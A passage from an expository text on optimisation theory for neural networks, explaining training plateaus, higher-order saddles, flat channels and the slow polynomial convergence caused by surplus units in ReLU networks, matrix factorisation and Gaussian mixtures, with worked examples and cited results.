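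The second kind of failure occurs without a crossing, when the loss rises too slowly with distance from the solution set along a whole piece of it. If the loss grows as r^p, where r is the distance from the set, the gradient is proportional to r^(p−1), and the squared gradient divided by the loss is proportional to r^(p−2). For p = 2 this ratio is constant, which satisfies the PL condition. For p = 3 or 4 it goes to zero as the weights approach the solution, so convergence is sublinear, as in the 1/t³ result of Xu and Du.

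Safran and colleagues proved that surplus ReLU units cause this kind of failure. Their teacher has k units of length 1 that point at right angles to each other, all outgoing weights are fixed at 1, and the loss averages over random Gaussian inputs. A student with exactly k units has isolated solutions, and the curvature around them is at least 0.09 in every direction, so convergence is linear once the student is close enough. With even one more unit, the PL condition fails around every solution at which no unit has zero weights. To show this, they take two student units that share a teacher unit's direction and shift one sideways by ε and the other by −ε, so that the sum of their weights stays the same. The loss then grows as ε³ and the squared gradient as ε⁴, so their ratio shrinks with ε. (Their written proof gives the loss as order ε, but the first-order terms in its formula cancel. The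 theorem survives the correction.)

They also show that such shifts are rare. When each teacher unit has m copies in the student and all copies of a unit shift together, the curvature is at least about 0.09m, which is higher than without the copies. The loss is nearly flat only along displacements that nearly cancel, and a random displacement is unlikely to be one of them. Their rarity is only partly reassuring, because gradient descent quickly removes the other displacements and leaves these. Adding random perturbations to gradient descent helps in theory, but the guarantee that Safran and colleagues prove for functions with this property needs a number of steps that grows roughly as 1/δ⁴, where δ is the squared distance to the solution.

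Both behaviours can occur on the solution set of a single network. Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, analyse a student network with two units, two inputs and an exponential activation that learns a one-unit target. Its perfect solutions form three pieces. On two of them, one unit has a zero outgoing weight, and gradient flow converges to almost every point at a linear rate if there are at least four suitable training examples. On the third, the two units coincide, and convergence is generally not linear with at least five examples. The path there also bends towards the directions of zero curvature, as the argument about cancelling displacements predicts.

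The transition from fast to slow convergence is gradual. At a solution where the surplus unit has a zero outgoing weight and its incoming weights differ from the useful unit's by a small δ, the surplus unit's output is almost what the useful unit could produce by slightly adjusting its own weights. The remainder is of order δ². The smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian is therefore of order δ⁴, so halving δ reduces it sixteenfold. Convergence near such a solution is still linear, but it becomes arbitrarily slow as δ approaches zero.

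## Why does learning stall where units coincide or switch off?

Gradient descent can also slow down near a saddle far from any solution, because the gradient there is tiny. The time the weights take to escape depends heavily on the shape of the saddle.

In the two-weight network f(x) = uvx, again trained to output 1 when x = 1, weights that both start at 0.001 stay equal. Under gradient flow, their common value w follows dw/dt = w(1 − w²), which is almost dw/dt = w while w is small. The weights therefore grow exponentially and take a time of about ln(1000), or 7, to get near 1. For most of that time the loss stays close to its starting value of ½. A network with one more layer computes uvsx, and if its three weights also start at 0.001, their common value follows dw/dt = w²(1 − w³). While w is small, w ≈ 1/(1000 − t), so these weights take a time of about 1000 to get near 1.

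With two weights, the loss near the origin is about ½ − uv. Its Hessian has an eigenvalue of −1, so the loss curves downwards in one direction. With three weights, the loss is about ½ − uvs, and every second derivative at the origin is zero, which makes the origin a higher-order saddle. Starting ten times closer to the origin adds only 2.3 to the wait with two weights, but multiplies it by ten with three.

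At an ordinary saddle, where the curvature in the steepest downhill direction is −κ, a small displacement δ in that direction grows as δe^(κt), so escape takes about ln(1/δ)/κ. Because this time depends only logarithmically on the starting distance, a long stall there usually means that κ is small.

At the origin every unit is switched off. In a tanh network with one hidden layer, units with small weights are almost linear, and the loss is about ½⟨y²⟩ − (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …)·⟨yx⟩. The escape rate κ is the length of the vector ⟨yx⟩, which measures how strongly the inputs correlate with the correct answers. If there is no such correlation, as when the correct answer is the product of three independent inputs with mean zero, the origin is a higher-order saddle even with one hidden layer. The time to escape then grows as one over the square of the weights' starting size.

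### Units that stay alike

A network can also stall because its units are too similar. *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1995) solved the teacher–student problem for online learning, in which every step uses a fresh example. The method tracks the dot products between weight vectors, called overlaps, instead of the weights themselves. Two student units with 1,000 inputs each have 2,000 incoming weights in total. If the outgoing weights are held at 1, the loss depends on only seven changing overlaps, three among the student's weight vectors and four between student and teacher. This description becomes exact as the number of inputs grows, according to Saad and Solla's *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*.

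Training in this setting typically has a symmetric phase, in which every student unit overlaps about equally with every teacher unit and the loss hardly falls. Eventually each student unit specialises by aligning with one teacher unit, and the loss drops again.

The loss can be worked out by hand for two student units and two perpendicular teacher units of length 1. Let the inputs be Gaussian with variance 1, and let the activation be the error function erf(z/√2), an S-shaped curve much like tanh. A student that outputs zero has a loss of ⅓. The best student with two identical units has a loss of 0.0116, with both units pointing halfway between the teacher's units and having a squared length of ⅓. The student can therefore remove more than 96% of the loss while its two units are still identical.

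Near this point, errors in the direction the two student units share shrink at a rate of 0.59 under gradient flow, whereas the difference that aligns them with separate teacher units grows at a rate of only 0.066. Each tenfold increase in that difference takes about 35 units of time. If the student starts with random weights and N inputs, each of its units will by chance overlap slightly more with one teacher unit than the other, by an amount of order 1/√N. The plateau therefore lengthens only logarithmically with N. Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, compared N = 100,000 with N = 10,000,000 in a similar two-unit problem and found the plateau only slightly longer at the larger N.

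These stalls also occur with more units. Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, attribute them to permutation symmetry. For a very large number of hidden units and student weight vectors of constant length, they calculate a loss of ⅓ − 1/π, or about 0.015, for an unspecialised student, compared with ⅓ for a student unrelated to the teacher. They then trained students with ten hidden units and 150 inputs on 7,500 examples, each reused many times. At moderate learning rates, the plateaus lay close to the predicted values, and a single run could pass through several. Freeman and Saad (1997), in *The Dynamics of On-line Learning in Radial Basis Function Networks*, describe the same sequence of a symmetric phase, symmetry breaking and convergence in networks whose units respond to the distance between the input and a centre.

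All these plateaus can occur without surplus width, when the student has exactly as many units as the teacher. The redundancy is temporary and lasts only while the student's units are alike, when a two-unit student computes a function that one unit could.

### Two units, two slow variables

Amari, Ozeki and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamics of Learning in MLP*, review an analysis that Wei, Amari and others published in 2008. It covers a network with two hidden units and one output, and it replaces the weights with variables that separate fast motion from slow motion. The two slow ones are

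h = w₂ − w₁ and z = (a₂ − a₁)/(a₁ + a₂).

The overlap variable h is the difference between the incoming weights, and is zero when the units coincide. The elimination variable z measures how unevenly the two units share the outgoing weight. At z = 1 or z = −1 one of them has none, so it has no effect on the output. The fast variables are the total outgoing weight a = a₁ + a₂ and the average incoming weights w, in which each unit counts in proportion to its outgoing weight. For small h, the earlier formula for copies that separate becomes

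f(x) ≈ aσ(w·x) + (a/8)(1 − z²)σ″(w·x)(h·x)².

The first term is a single unit and contains neither h nor z. Training therefore quickly brings a and w to the best fit that one unit can achieve, while h and z hardly move. After that, up to positive factors,

dh/dt ∝ −(1 − z²)Ah and dz/dt ∝ z(h·Ah),

where A = a⟨eσ″(w·x)xxᵀ⟩ is the matrix in Fukumizu and Amari's criterion.

If A has only positive eigenvalues, the line h = 0 attracts the weights where z lies between −1 and 1, the stretch of local minima that the criterion identifies, and repels them elsewhere. Meanwhile, z moves away from 0 at a speed proportional to the square of h. If A has only negative eigenvalues, the attracting and repelling parts swap, and z moves towards 0.

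Two different stalls follow, here for positive A:

- **On the line.** If h shrinks to almost nothing while z is still between −1 and 1, z stops moving too. Gradient flow never leaves. In stochastic gradient descent, random errors in the gradient can make z drift until it passes 1 or −1, where h starts to grow and the loss falls again.
- **Near the line.** If z passes 1 or −1 while h is small but not negligible, the weights escape without help from noise. They still move slowly throughout, because the speed of h is proportional to h and the speed of z to h².

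Amari and colleagues call the line a Milnor attractor, a set that attracts many starting points although part of it repels. They call the surfaces z = 1 and z = −1 "escaping walls". The position of the optimum relative to the singularities also matters. *Slow dynamics due to singularities of hierarchical learning machines* compares several such positions and describes a "quasi-plateau" that differs from the usual plateau.

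### Noise can prolong the stall

Noise can hold the units together, even though random drift alone should let them escape faster as noise increases. Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara (2020), in *Noise-induced degeneration in online learning*, trained two tanh units without biases to copy 2tanh(x) − tanh(4x), which needs both units. Each step used one random input and a learning rate of 0.1.

With an input variance of 1, the two incoming weights had merged by about 10,000 steps, and the two outgoing weights had become nearly equal by about 30,000. After 100,000 steps, about 20% of the runs were still trapped in that state.

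Noise equalises the outgoing weights. Let s be half the difference between the outgoing weights, r half the difference between the incoming weights, and p the average of the incoming weights. Sato and colleagues show that a training step multiplies s by about 1 − ηC, where η is the learning rate and C = 2r²x²/cosh⁴(px), and adds a small term proportional to r. If r is zero, s doesn't change. Random inputs keep r fluctuating around zero, so r² is positive on average and s shrinks. This moves z towards 0, the point on the attracting segment farthest from both exits.

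They also averaged the escape time over 100,000 starting points and 1,000 noise sequences for each of several input variances. The escape time was long at a variance of about 0.004, shorter at intermediate values and long again from about 0.15. Changing the input variance also changes the task, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of noise. At a variance of 0.004, a typical input is about 0.06. Both the target and the units are almost linear for inputs that small, which weakens the force that separates the units.

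### A stall on the way to overfitting

In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, Maleknia and Sato (2026) trained the same two-unit network on a target that needs only one unit, 2tanh(x), so the network was over-parametrised. They ran two million steps of gradient descent on 100 examples, once with exact labels and once with random label errors of standard deviation 0.2. In both runs the weights first approached a singular region, where the loss stayed on a plateau, and then moved towards values that compute the target. With exact labels the training loss kept falling. With noisy labels it flattened again, and the weights eventually moved to a solution that fits the label errors. Maleknia and Sato call this a "saddle-saddle-attractor" scenario. The two runs were almost identical early on, so the network learned the label errors only late in training.

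Fukumizu and Amari's matrix A explains why the second stall is so long. Near the target function, the remaining errors are essentially the label errors, and A averages them over 100 examples. That average is typically of order 0.2/√100 = 0.02, before the other factors in A, so the units separate very slowly. More data or smaller label errors would prolong the stall, but this does no harm here because the network is close to the right function.

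Maleknia and Sato prove that once the labels contain errors, weights that compute the target exactly are never a critical point of the loss. They also state that, under mild conditions, almost every starting point leads to the overfitted solution, but their proof shows only that the best fit is unique, apart from reordering the units and flipping signs, and not that training reaches it. In a network with one input and no biases, part of the line of split one-unit fits generally consists of local minima, and training that starts close enough to those minima must end there. All the trajectories in the experiments reached the same solution, so such starting points may be rare on these data.

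### How common are the traps?

Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, looked for attracting segments in networks with two inputs, one output and one to five hidden units. For each width, they ran gradient flow to convergence from 100 to 1,600 random starting points. Without biases, 10% to 30% of runs ended with two units having identical incoming weights. When each unit had a bias, almost no runs ended this way.

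Several outputs remove the traps for a reason that a short calculation makes clear. Each unit now has a vector of outgoing weights, one per output, and an error eₖ for each output k. Separate the incoming weights of two copies by h, add a vector b to the outgoing weights of the first copy and subtract it from those of the second. To leading order, the loss changes by

−Σₖ bₖ h·⟨eₖσ′(w·x)x⟩.

Reversing b reverses the sign of this change. Unless all the averages ⟨eₖσ′(w·x)x⟩ are zero, some combination of h and b therefore lowers the loss, and every point on the line is a saddle. With one output, the average is zero at any critical point where the unit's outgoing weight is nonzero. With several outputs, only the sum of the averages weighted by the unit's outgoing weights has to be zero. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues cite a theorem by Petzka and Sminchisescu (2021) that requires all the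 averages to be zero and a matrix A to have eigenvalues of one sign. Petzka and Sminchisescu consider it extremely unlikely that practical networks meet both conditions.

This fits a separate study by Yoshida, Karakida, Okada and Amari (2019), which, according to Yoshida and Okada, found that plateaus weaken when a network has several outputs. But Yoshida and Okada still saw plateaus when they trained a small ReLU network with three outputs to classify iris flowers.

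Amari and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for large networks. They argue that when a two-unit network is part of a larger one, error signals from the rest of the network remove the attracting part of the line, provided that the best solution isn't singular. The result covers smooth S-shaped activation functions but not the ReLU. They also note that any network with one output and more than one hidden unit has the same problem, so adding hidden units alone doesn't solve it. This is consistent with the small networks without biases, where 10% to 30% of runs were trapped.

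Turning a trap into a saddle doesn't guarantee a fast escape. Amari and colleagues say that large networks still have many saddles with eigenvalues close to zero, near which ordinary gradient descent is slow, so they recommend natural gradient descent instead. In the calculation for several outputs, the downhill curvature depends on the averages ⟨eₖσ′(w·x)x⟩, which shrink as the errors do, so an escape that is quick early in training can be slow later.

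### Flat channels to infinity

Two units can also become nearly identical without being redundant. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues found long channels in the loss landscape along which two units' incoming weights converge while their outgoing weights grow without limit, one positive and the other negative. Let the incoming weights be w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1, and let the outgoing weights be c/2 + a/(2ε) and c/2 − a/(2ε). As ε goes to zero, the pair's output approaches

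cσ(w·x) + a(Δ·x)σ′(w·x).

The second term is the limit of a difference quotient. It multiplies a linear function of the input by σ′(w·x), which acts as a gate that lets more of the linear function through for some inputs than for others. Other network designs build in such gated linear units. Here a pair of ordinary units approximates one, and merging the pair would destroy it. The approximation improves as ε shrinks, but becomes exact only in the limit of infinite outgoing weights.

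The loss along a channel exceeds its final value by an amount proportional to ε². The difference D between the two outgoing weights is a/ε, so this excess is proportional to 1/D². The slope along the channel is therefore proportional to 1/D³, which agrees with the paper's result that the slope falls as ε³. Under gradient flow, D then grows only as the fourth root of time and the excess loss falls as one over the square root of time, so reducing the excess tenfold takes a hundred times as long. Even with small networks and specialised solvers, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues never got 1/ε beyond a few hundred by following the flow.

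Gradient descent with finite steps stops earlier, because the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grows as 1/ε² and the steps become unstable once ε falls below a multiple of the square root of the learning rate. In a network with two hidden units and four weights, stochastic gradient descent and the Adam optimiser both found the entrance to a channel easily but got stuck near it, in what looks like an ordinary flat minimum.

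Channels are common in small networks. The researchers trained 4,420 networks on five kinds of regression task, mostly with one hidden layer of 2 to 16 units. They counted a run as a channel if three conditions held:

- the weights had a total length above 1,000;
- two units' incoming weights pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine within 0.001 of 1;
- more than 90% of the weight updates lay in the directions that belong to the channel.

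Channels appeared on every task and more often when the target function was rough. Their final losses were similar to those of ordinary minima, and in the four-weight example the lowest loss lies at the end of a channel. Slow progress therefore doesn't mean the network has settled on a poor solution. Units that nearly coincide don't always reduce what a network can compute, although a measure that classes similar units as redundant would count a channel as lost capacity. The researchers expect channels in large models too but haven't yet measured how often they occur there.

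### The data decide how visible a plateau is

Plateaus were a familiar problem in the 1990s, but Yoshida and Okada note that they seldom appear in modern practice. Plateaus occurred when they trained a network on the iris dataset, but not when they trained one with 20 hidden units on handwritten digits. Because those networks differ in size, they also trained a single architecture, with two hidden units and one output, to copy a teacher network on inputs from each dataset. Plateaus still occurred with the iris inputs but not with the digits.

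To explain it, they extended Saad and Solla's equations to inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. The eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. With very many inputs, the learning dynamics depend on the data only through these eigenvalues. Yoshida and Okada solved the equations for two student and two teacher units with outgoing weights of 1. They counted the student as on a plateau whenever the logarithm of its loss was falling at less than half its final rate.

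When all the eigenvalues equal μ, reducing μ makes the plateau longer and lower. Its length grows faster than 1/μ, the slowdown of a purely linear network, because of the shape of the activation function. With small inputs an S-shaped unit is almost linear, and two identical units can match the sum of two linear units exactly. The remaining error comes from the cubic part of the curve and is proportional to μ^(3/2), so the loss on the plateau is proportional to μ³. The rate at which the units separate is proportional to the product of that error, σ″ (proportional to μ^(1/2)) and the square of an input (proportional to μ). This rate is therefore also proportional to μ³, and halving the variance μ makes the plateau about eight times as long when μ is small.

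The average eigenvalue is about 15.9 for the iris data and 0.112 for the digits, so the theory predicts a comparatively short plateau at high loss for the iris data and a long one at low loss for the digits. Yoshida and Okada suggest that the digits may have a plateau that goes unnoticed because the loss is so low.

A wider spread of eigenvalues shortens the plateau even when their average stays the same. Yoshida and Okada found this by giving half the directions a variance of 1 − d and the other half 1 + d, then varying d. They derived it for two hidden units and a single output, so it shows that the data alone can change a plateau's length, but not how much the data contributes to the smooth training of large networks.

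## Why can one surplus neuron slow the final approach to a solution?

After the last plateau, training brings the weights close to a solution, and its speed then depends on how the loss rises around that solution. An example with a single variable x, which starts at 1 and follows gradient flow, shows how large this effect can be.

If the loss is ½x², then dx/dt = −x, so x = e^(−t) and the loss is ½e^(−2t). If the loss is ¼x⁴, then dx/dt = −x³, so 1/x² grows at a constant rate of 2. This gives 1/x² = 1 + 2t and a loss of 1/(4(1 + 2t)²).

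| Loss to reach | Time with ½x² | Time with ¼x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 | 250 |
| 10⁻¹² | 13.5 | 250,000 |

The quadratic and quartic losses take the same time to reach 0.01. After that, each millionfold reduction adds 6.9 units of time with the quadratic loss but multiplies the elapsed time by about 1,000 with the quartic loss.

Other powers follow the same pattern. If the loss grows as r^p, where r is the distance from the solution and p is above 2, the distance eventually falls as t^(−1/(p−2)) and the loss as t^(−p/(p−2)). The loss therefore falls as 1/t² near duplicated smooth units, where p = 4, and as 1/t³ near duplicated ReLU units, where p = 3. Showing that training from random weights ends at such duplicates requires a proof.

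### A surplus column in a matrix

Matrix factorisation is the simplest model in which a surplus unit produces a quartic loss. The task is to approximate a symmetric n × n matrix M, with r positive eigenvalues and no negative ones, by XXᵀ, where X is an n × k matrix. A two-layer linear network whose layers share the weights X computes XXᵀ, so each column of X acts as a hidden unit. The model is exactly parametrised when k = r. The loss is ½‖XXᵀ − M‖², half the sum of the squared errors over all entries.

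Let M be the 2 × 2 matrix with 1 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere, so that r = 1. With one column, a point near the solution has entries 1 and b. The errors are b in the two off-diagonal places and b² in the bottom right, so the loss is b² + ½b⁴. The loss is approximately quadratic near b = 0, so convergence is linear.

Now add a second column. Rotating the two columns into each other leaves XXᵀ unchanged, so we can choose them so that the top row is (1, 0). Call the bottom row (b, c). The off-diagonal errors are still b, but the error in the bottom right is now b² + c², and the loss is

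b² + ½(b² + c²)².

The entry b is multiplied by the 1 in the top row, so it causes an error proportional to b. The surplus entry c is multiplied only by itself, so it causes an error of c². At b = 0 the loss is therefore ½c⁴. Under gradient flow dc/dt = −2c³, and the squared error c⁴ eventually falls as 1/(16t²).

In *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing*, Xiong, Ding and Du (2023) use the same mechanism to derive a lower bound on the error for random starts. They draw the entries of X from a Gaussian distribution with a small scale α and run gradient descent. After an initial phase, the squared error at step t is at least a constant times α⁴/t², whereas with k = r it falls exponentially. They also point out that earlier theorems by other researchers combine to give an upper bound of order 1/t², so the power of t is settled.

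The proof tracks the rows of X in coordinates that make M diagonal, where the first r rows carry the signal and the other n − r rows should be zero. Let A be the sum of the squared lengths of those other rows. Xiong and colleagues show that each of them still has a squared length of at least α²/8 when the initial phase ends, and that each later step multiplies A by at least 1 − CηA, where C is a constant and η is the learning rate. Because the fraction A can lose per step shrinks as A shrinks, 1/A grows at most linearly and A falls no faster than 1/t. Each squared length is also a diagonal entry of XXᵀ − M, so the squared error is at least A²/n. The signal rows, by contrast, converge at a linear rate.

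The theorem requires a large surplus. The number of columns k must exceed a constant times ((rκ)²·log(r√σ₁/α))⁴, where σ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of M and κ is its ratio to the smallest positive one. Even with r = κ = σ₁ = 1 and α = 0.01, that fourth power is about 450. One surplus column is enough to create the quartic direction, but the theorem doesn't cover k = r + 1 in general. It also assumes that the loss compares every entry of XXᵀ with M, whereas in matrix sensing proper the learner has only a limited number of measurements of M.

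### Two ReLU units that learn one

Xu and Du prove the corresponding result for neurons. Their student sums n ReLU units whose outgoing weights all equal 1, and their teacher is one ReLU unit with weights v. The loss averages over Gaussian inputs. Their warm-up case, a symmetric pair of student units, shows where the rate comes from.

Let v have length 1 and place the two units on either side of it, at ½v + su and ½v − su, where u is a direction of length 1 at right angles to v. The two weight vectors add up to v, so the student is exactly right for every input that switches both units on or both off. It errs only on inputs that fall between the two kinks. If each unit makes a small angle θ with the teacher, the share of inputs between the kinks is 2θ/π and the error on each is of order θ. The pull that closes the gap is therefore of order θ². Working out the constants from their formula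 for the gradient gives, for small angles,

dθ/dt = −θ²/π and L ≈ θ³/(6π).

The angle θ then falls as π/t and the loss as 1.6/t³. A single neuron at the same angle is wrong on about half of all inputs, so its gradient is proportional to θ and its loss falls as e^(−t).

Time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If both units in the pair start 45 degrees from the teacher, the initial loss is 0.045. The pair takes a time of about 13 to remove 99% of that loss, while a single unit that starts at the same loss and converges at its final rate throughout takes about 5. To reach a loss of 10⁻⁶, the pair takes about 116 and the single unit about 11. To reach 10⁻¹², the pair takes about 11,800, or about 236,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, and the single unit takes about 25.

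For random starting weights, Xu and Du divide training into three phases:

1. All the units start tiny, so the student's output is close to zero and each unit responds almost only to the teacher. Every unit turns towards the teacher while it is still short. By the end of the phase, the units' components along the teacher's direction differ by at most a factor of two.
2. The units lengthen together. The missing length, which is the teacher's length minus the sum of those components, shrinks by a factor of about 1 − nη/2 per step. The units also push each other sideways, so one unit's angle can grow because another's is large. Xu and Du handle this by bounding the sum of sin²(θᵢ/2) over all units instead of each angle on its own.
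3. Only the differences between the units remain. Here they prove that the length of the gradient is at least a constant times L^(2/3).

The third phase gives the upper bound on the loss. In this phase the gradient norm is at least a constant times L^(2/3). Under gradient flow dL/dt = −‖∇L‖², so dL/dt is at most −cL^(4/3) for some positive constant c. L^(−1/3) then grows at least linearly in time, so L falls at least as fast as 1/t³. (Under the PL condition the exponent in the gradient bound would be ½ instead of ⅔, and the loss would fall exponentially.) The gradient falls as 1/t², and the sum of 1/t² over all steps is finite, so the units move only a limited distance during this phase. This keeps every unit's length between 1/(4n) and 4/n of the teacher's, away from zero, where the loss isn't smooth.

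### Why the loss cannot fall faster

To rule out anything faster than 1/t³, Xu and Du track how far apart the student units are. Let zᵢ be the part of unit i's weight vector at right angles to the teacher, and let

Z = the sum of ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ over all pairs of units.

They show that Z shrinks at a rate of at most a constant times Z², so 1/Z grows at most linearly with time t. Z is therefore at least of order 1/t, as the angle was for the symmetric pair.

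They also show that the loss is at least a constant times Z³, the same cubic growth that occurs when copies of a ReLU separate. The rest of the network cannot cancel the error between two units' kinks, because all the outgoing weights are positive and the teacher has only one kink. Since Z is at least of order 1/t, the loss is at least of order 1/t³.

With a single student unit there are no pairs, so Z is always zero and convergence is exponential. The same is true if all the units point exactly along the teacher or are identical. Identical units behave like one unit that learns v/n with a learning rate n times larger. Random weights have zero probability of starting in either state, and the identical state is unstable because gradient flow amplifies any small difference in the units' sideways directions.

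The two bounds determine the power of t but not how the loss depends on the width n, since the upper bound grows as n⁴ while the lower bound shrinks as n^(−17). They therefore don't show whether the final approach is slower or faster with ten surplus neurons than with one.

The proof also assumes starting weights of order n^(−4226), which is about 10^(−1272) for two units. Standard double-precision arithmetic can't represent a positive number below about 10^(−324). The rate seems to hold far more widely, though. In Xu and Du's experiments, the weights started at a scale of 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.05, and the exponent still moved towards −3 for students with two or more units.

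### Error-function units

The slow-down also occurs with error-function units and a two-unit teacher, which Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021) studied in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*. They scaled down the student's output in proportion to its width, so that a four-unit student needs two copies of each teacher unit. When the student and teacher had the same width, the error decayed exponentially. With a wider student, it decayed exponentially at first and then as 1/t².

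In the analysis of the four-unit student, two of the four kinds of displacement near the solution decay exponentially to leading order. In the other two, the copies of a teacher unit move in opposite directions, and the decay rate is zero to leading order. These displacements shrink only as 1/√t, as expected for a quartic loss.

Earlier studies without the output scaling found that the surplus student units didn't copy the teacher and that their weights shrank to zero. Two S-shaped units whose outgoing weights equal 1 can't split the output of one such unit between them, whereas two ReLU units with weight vectors half as long can. A surplus unit therefore produces this kind of tail only if training reaches a solution that uses it as a duplicate.

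### The same tail in mixture models

Statisticians met the same problem when they fitted too many clusters to data. They usually fit clusters with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating how likely each data point is to belong to each cluster and moving the cluster centres accordingly. In *Singularity, Misspecification, and the Convergence Rate of EM*, Dwivedi, Ho and colleagues (2018) used EM to fit two clusters, centred at θ and −θ, to data from a single Gaussian centred at zero, so the correct value of θ is 0.

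If the two clusters have equal weight, the mixture's average is zero for every θ. A small θ changes only the spread, by an amount of order θ², so the loss is of order θ⁴. Dwivedi and colleagues found that each step of EM with unlimited data changes θ to very nearly θ/(1 + θ²). Each step adds about 2 to 1/θ², so reducing θ from 1 to 0.01 takes about 5,000 steps.

With fixed weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the average of the mixture is −0.4θ, so a small θ can be detected directly from the average. Dwivedi and colleagues prove that θ then shrinks by at least 8% per step, so 55 or 56 steps are enough. This fast convergence depends on tying the two centres together. If both can move freely, they can shift in opposite directions by amounts that keep the weighted average at zero. *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures* proves that the displacements with zero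 curvature are exactly those that leave the weighted centre of each group of duplicates in place. For two free centres of equal weight on one Gaussian, every entry of the Hessian is ¼, so the curvature is ½ when the centres move equally in the same direction and 0 when they move equally in opposite directions.

The same behaviour occurs when there are several true clusters. *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of EM that takes one gradient step at a time. When the m true clusters are far apart and about equally large, a model with somewhat more than m log m clusters finds all of them from a random start with high probability. Close to the solution, the length of the gradient is at least a constant times L^(3/4), where L is the loss, so the loss after t steps is at most of order 1/t². This is only an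 upper bound, but Zhou and colleagues attribute the slow rate to the same cancellation between duplicates that move in opposite directions.

A surplus component can also slow the final approach without duplicating another component. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Over-Parameterized Score Matching for a Single Gaussian*, fit several centres to one Gaussian by score matching, the training objective of diffusion models. When the centres start at random around a point far from the Gaussian's true centre, exactly one converges with high probability and the others move off to infinity. The loss then falls as 1/t, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it can't fall as fast as 1/t^(1+ε) for any positive ε, whereas a single centre converges linearly. The receding centres affect fewer and fewer data points, so the force pushing them away weakens. In an experiment with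 five centres in three dimensions, all five converged from a distance of 4, but only one did from a distance of 6.

These rates apply to plain gradient methods and plain EM. Taking occasional long steps, preconditioning or, for matrices, replacing X and Xᵀ with two separate factors can restore a linear rate.

### How far the results reach

In Xu and Du's theorem, every outgoing weight equals 1, so a unit that points away from the teacher adds positive output that no other unit can cancel. Every unit that remains active must therefore become a copy of the teacher, and tiny starting weights ensure that all of them remain active. In an ordinary network the outgoing weights are trainable, so a surplus unit can also end with an outgoing weight of zero and a direction different from the teacher's. Convergence to such a solution is generally linear, as in the example of Luo and colleagues.

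The 1/t³ law holds for the average over all Gaussian inputs, but a real training set is finite. In the symmetric pair, the share of inputs between the kinks is about 2/t, so about 2N/t of N training examples lie there. After a time of about 2N, few or none are left, and the law no longer describes the training loss. For 1,000 examples, this rough estimate puts the end of the slow regime at a loss of around 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Smooth units do not leave the slow regime this way, because separating two copies changes the output for almost every input.

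Noise usually hides the tail well before that. For the balanced mixture, Dwivedi and colleagues show that with n data points in d dimensions, EM stops improving once the error in θ is about (d/n)^(1/4), after roughly √(n/d) steps. With 10,000 points in one dimension, that means an error of about 0.1 after about 100 steps. The unbalanced model reaches an error of about 0.01 after about 9 steps, which is log(n/d). (These figures leave out constants.) The balanced model's centres therefore take longer to compute and are less accurate, but its fitted distribution is hardly worse. Its loss is of order θ⁴, compared with θ² for the unbalanced model, so both losses come to about d/n.

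Surplus units can even help when the labels are noisy. Richert and colleagues added noise with a variance of 0.01 to the output of their two-unit teacher and trained students with two, four and six units. The wider students had lower final error, roughly in proportion to 1/K, where K is the student's width. Some or all of this gain may come from the output scaling, which also makes the effective learning rate proportional to 1/K, and smaller steps average out more noise. The exponentially slower approach to zero error made no difference because none of these students could reach zero error.

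The tail therefore matters mainly for problems that have an almost exact solution and need many correct digits. If the loss levels off at 1% of its starting value, the symmetric pair of ReLU units would take about three times as long as a single unit.

### Starting small and stopping early

Small starting weights can make the slow tail begin at a loss so low that further improvement is unnecessary. In the 2 × 2 matrix example, suppose X starts as α times the identity matrix, with α = 0.01. Under gradient flow X stays diagonal, and its two diagonal entries evolve independently. The signal entry p follows dp/dt = 2p(1 − p²) and grows exponentially until it gets close to 1. The surplus entry c follows dc/dt = −2c³, so it only shrinks from its starting value of 0.01.

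By time 6 the error in the signal is negligible, and the total squared error is about α⁴ = 10⁻⁸. The next tenfold reduction takes another 5,400 time units. Stopping training at time 6 therefore gives nearly all the benefit and avoids the slow final phase. With α = 0.1, the squared error at time 6 is about 6.5 × 10⁻⁵.

Starting with a smaller α adds little training time here, since the signal's growth time increases only as the logarithm of 1/α. It also never makes the tail worse, because the surplus entry satisfies 1/c² = 1/α² + 4t. After a very long time the starting scale no longer matters, and every run follows 1/(16t²). Xiong and colleagues note that their lower bound, which is proportional to α⁴, agrees with an earlier theorem by Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2021) that gradient descent first converges at a linear rate to an error that depends on α.

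ReLU units behave similarly, for a different reason. Both units, including the surplus one, grow to about half the teacher's length, but their components perpendicular to the teacher hardly grow. Suppose two units start with length α at right angles to the teacher, on opposite sides of it. Xu and Du's gradient formula implies that, while the units are short, their perpendicular components only double and their components along the teacher grow from zero to ½. Each unit is therefore at an angle of about 4α to the teacher when the last phase starts. For α = 0.01, this gives a loss of roughly 3 × 10⁻⁶, which the pair reaches by a time of about 7. The next tenfold reduction takes a further time of about 90.

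In deeper networks, small starting weights lengthen the initial plateau much more, because the origin is a higher-order saddle. Weights small enough to hide the slow final approach can add more time at the beginning of training than they save at the end.

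## Does reducing degeneracy speed up the training of deep networks?

The slow rates proved so far are for matrices or networks with one hidden layer, trained on a target of known size. For photographs, the required width is unknown, so researchers can't control the number of surplus units in the same way. Orhan and Pitkow instead compared the training speed of deep networks that have the same width but stay at different distances from singularities.

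### How a skip connection keeps units apart

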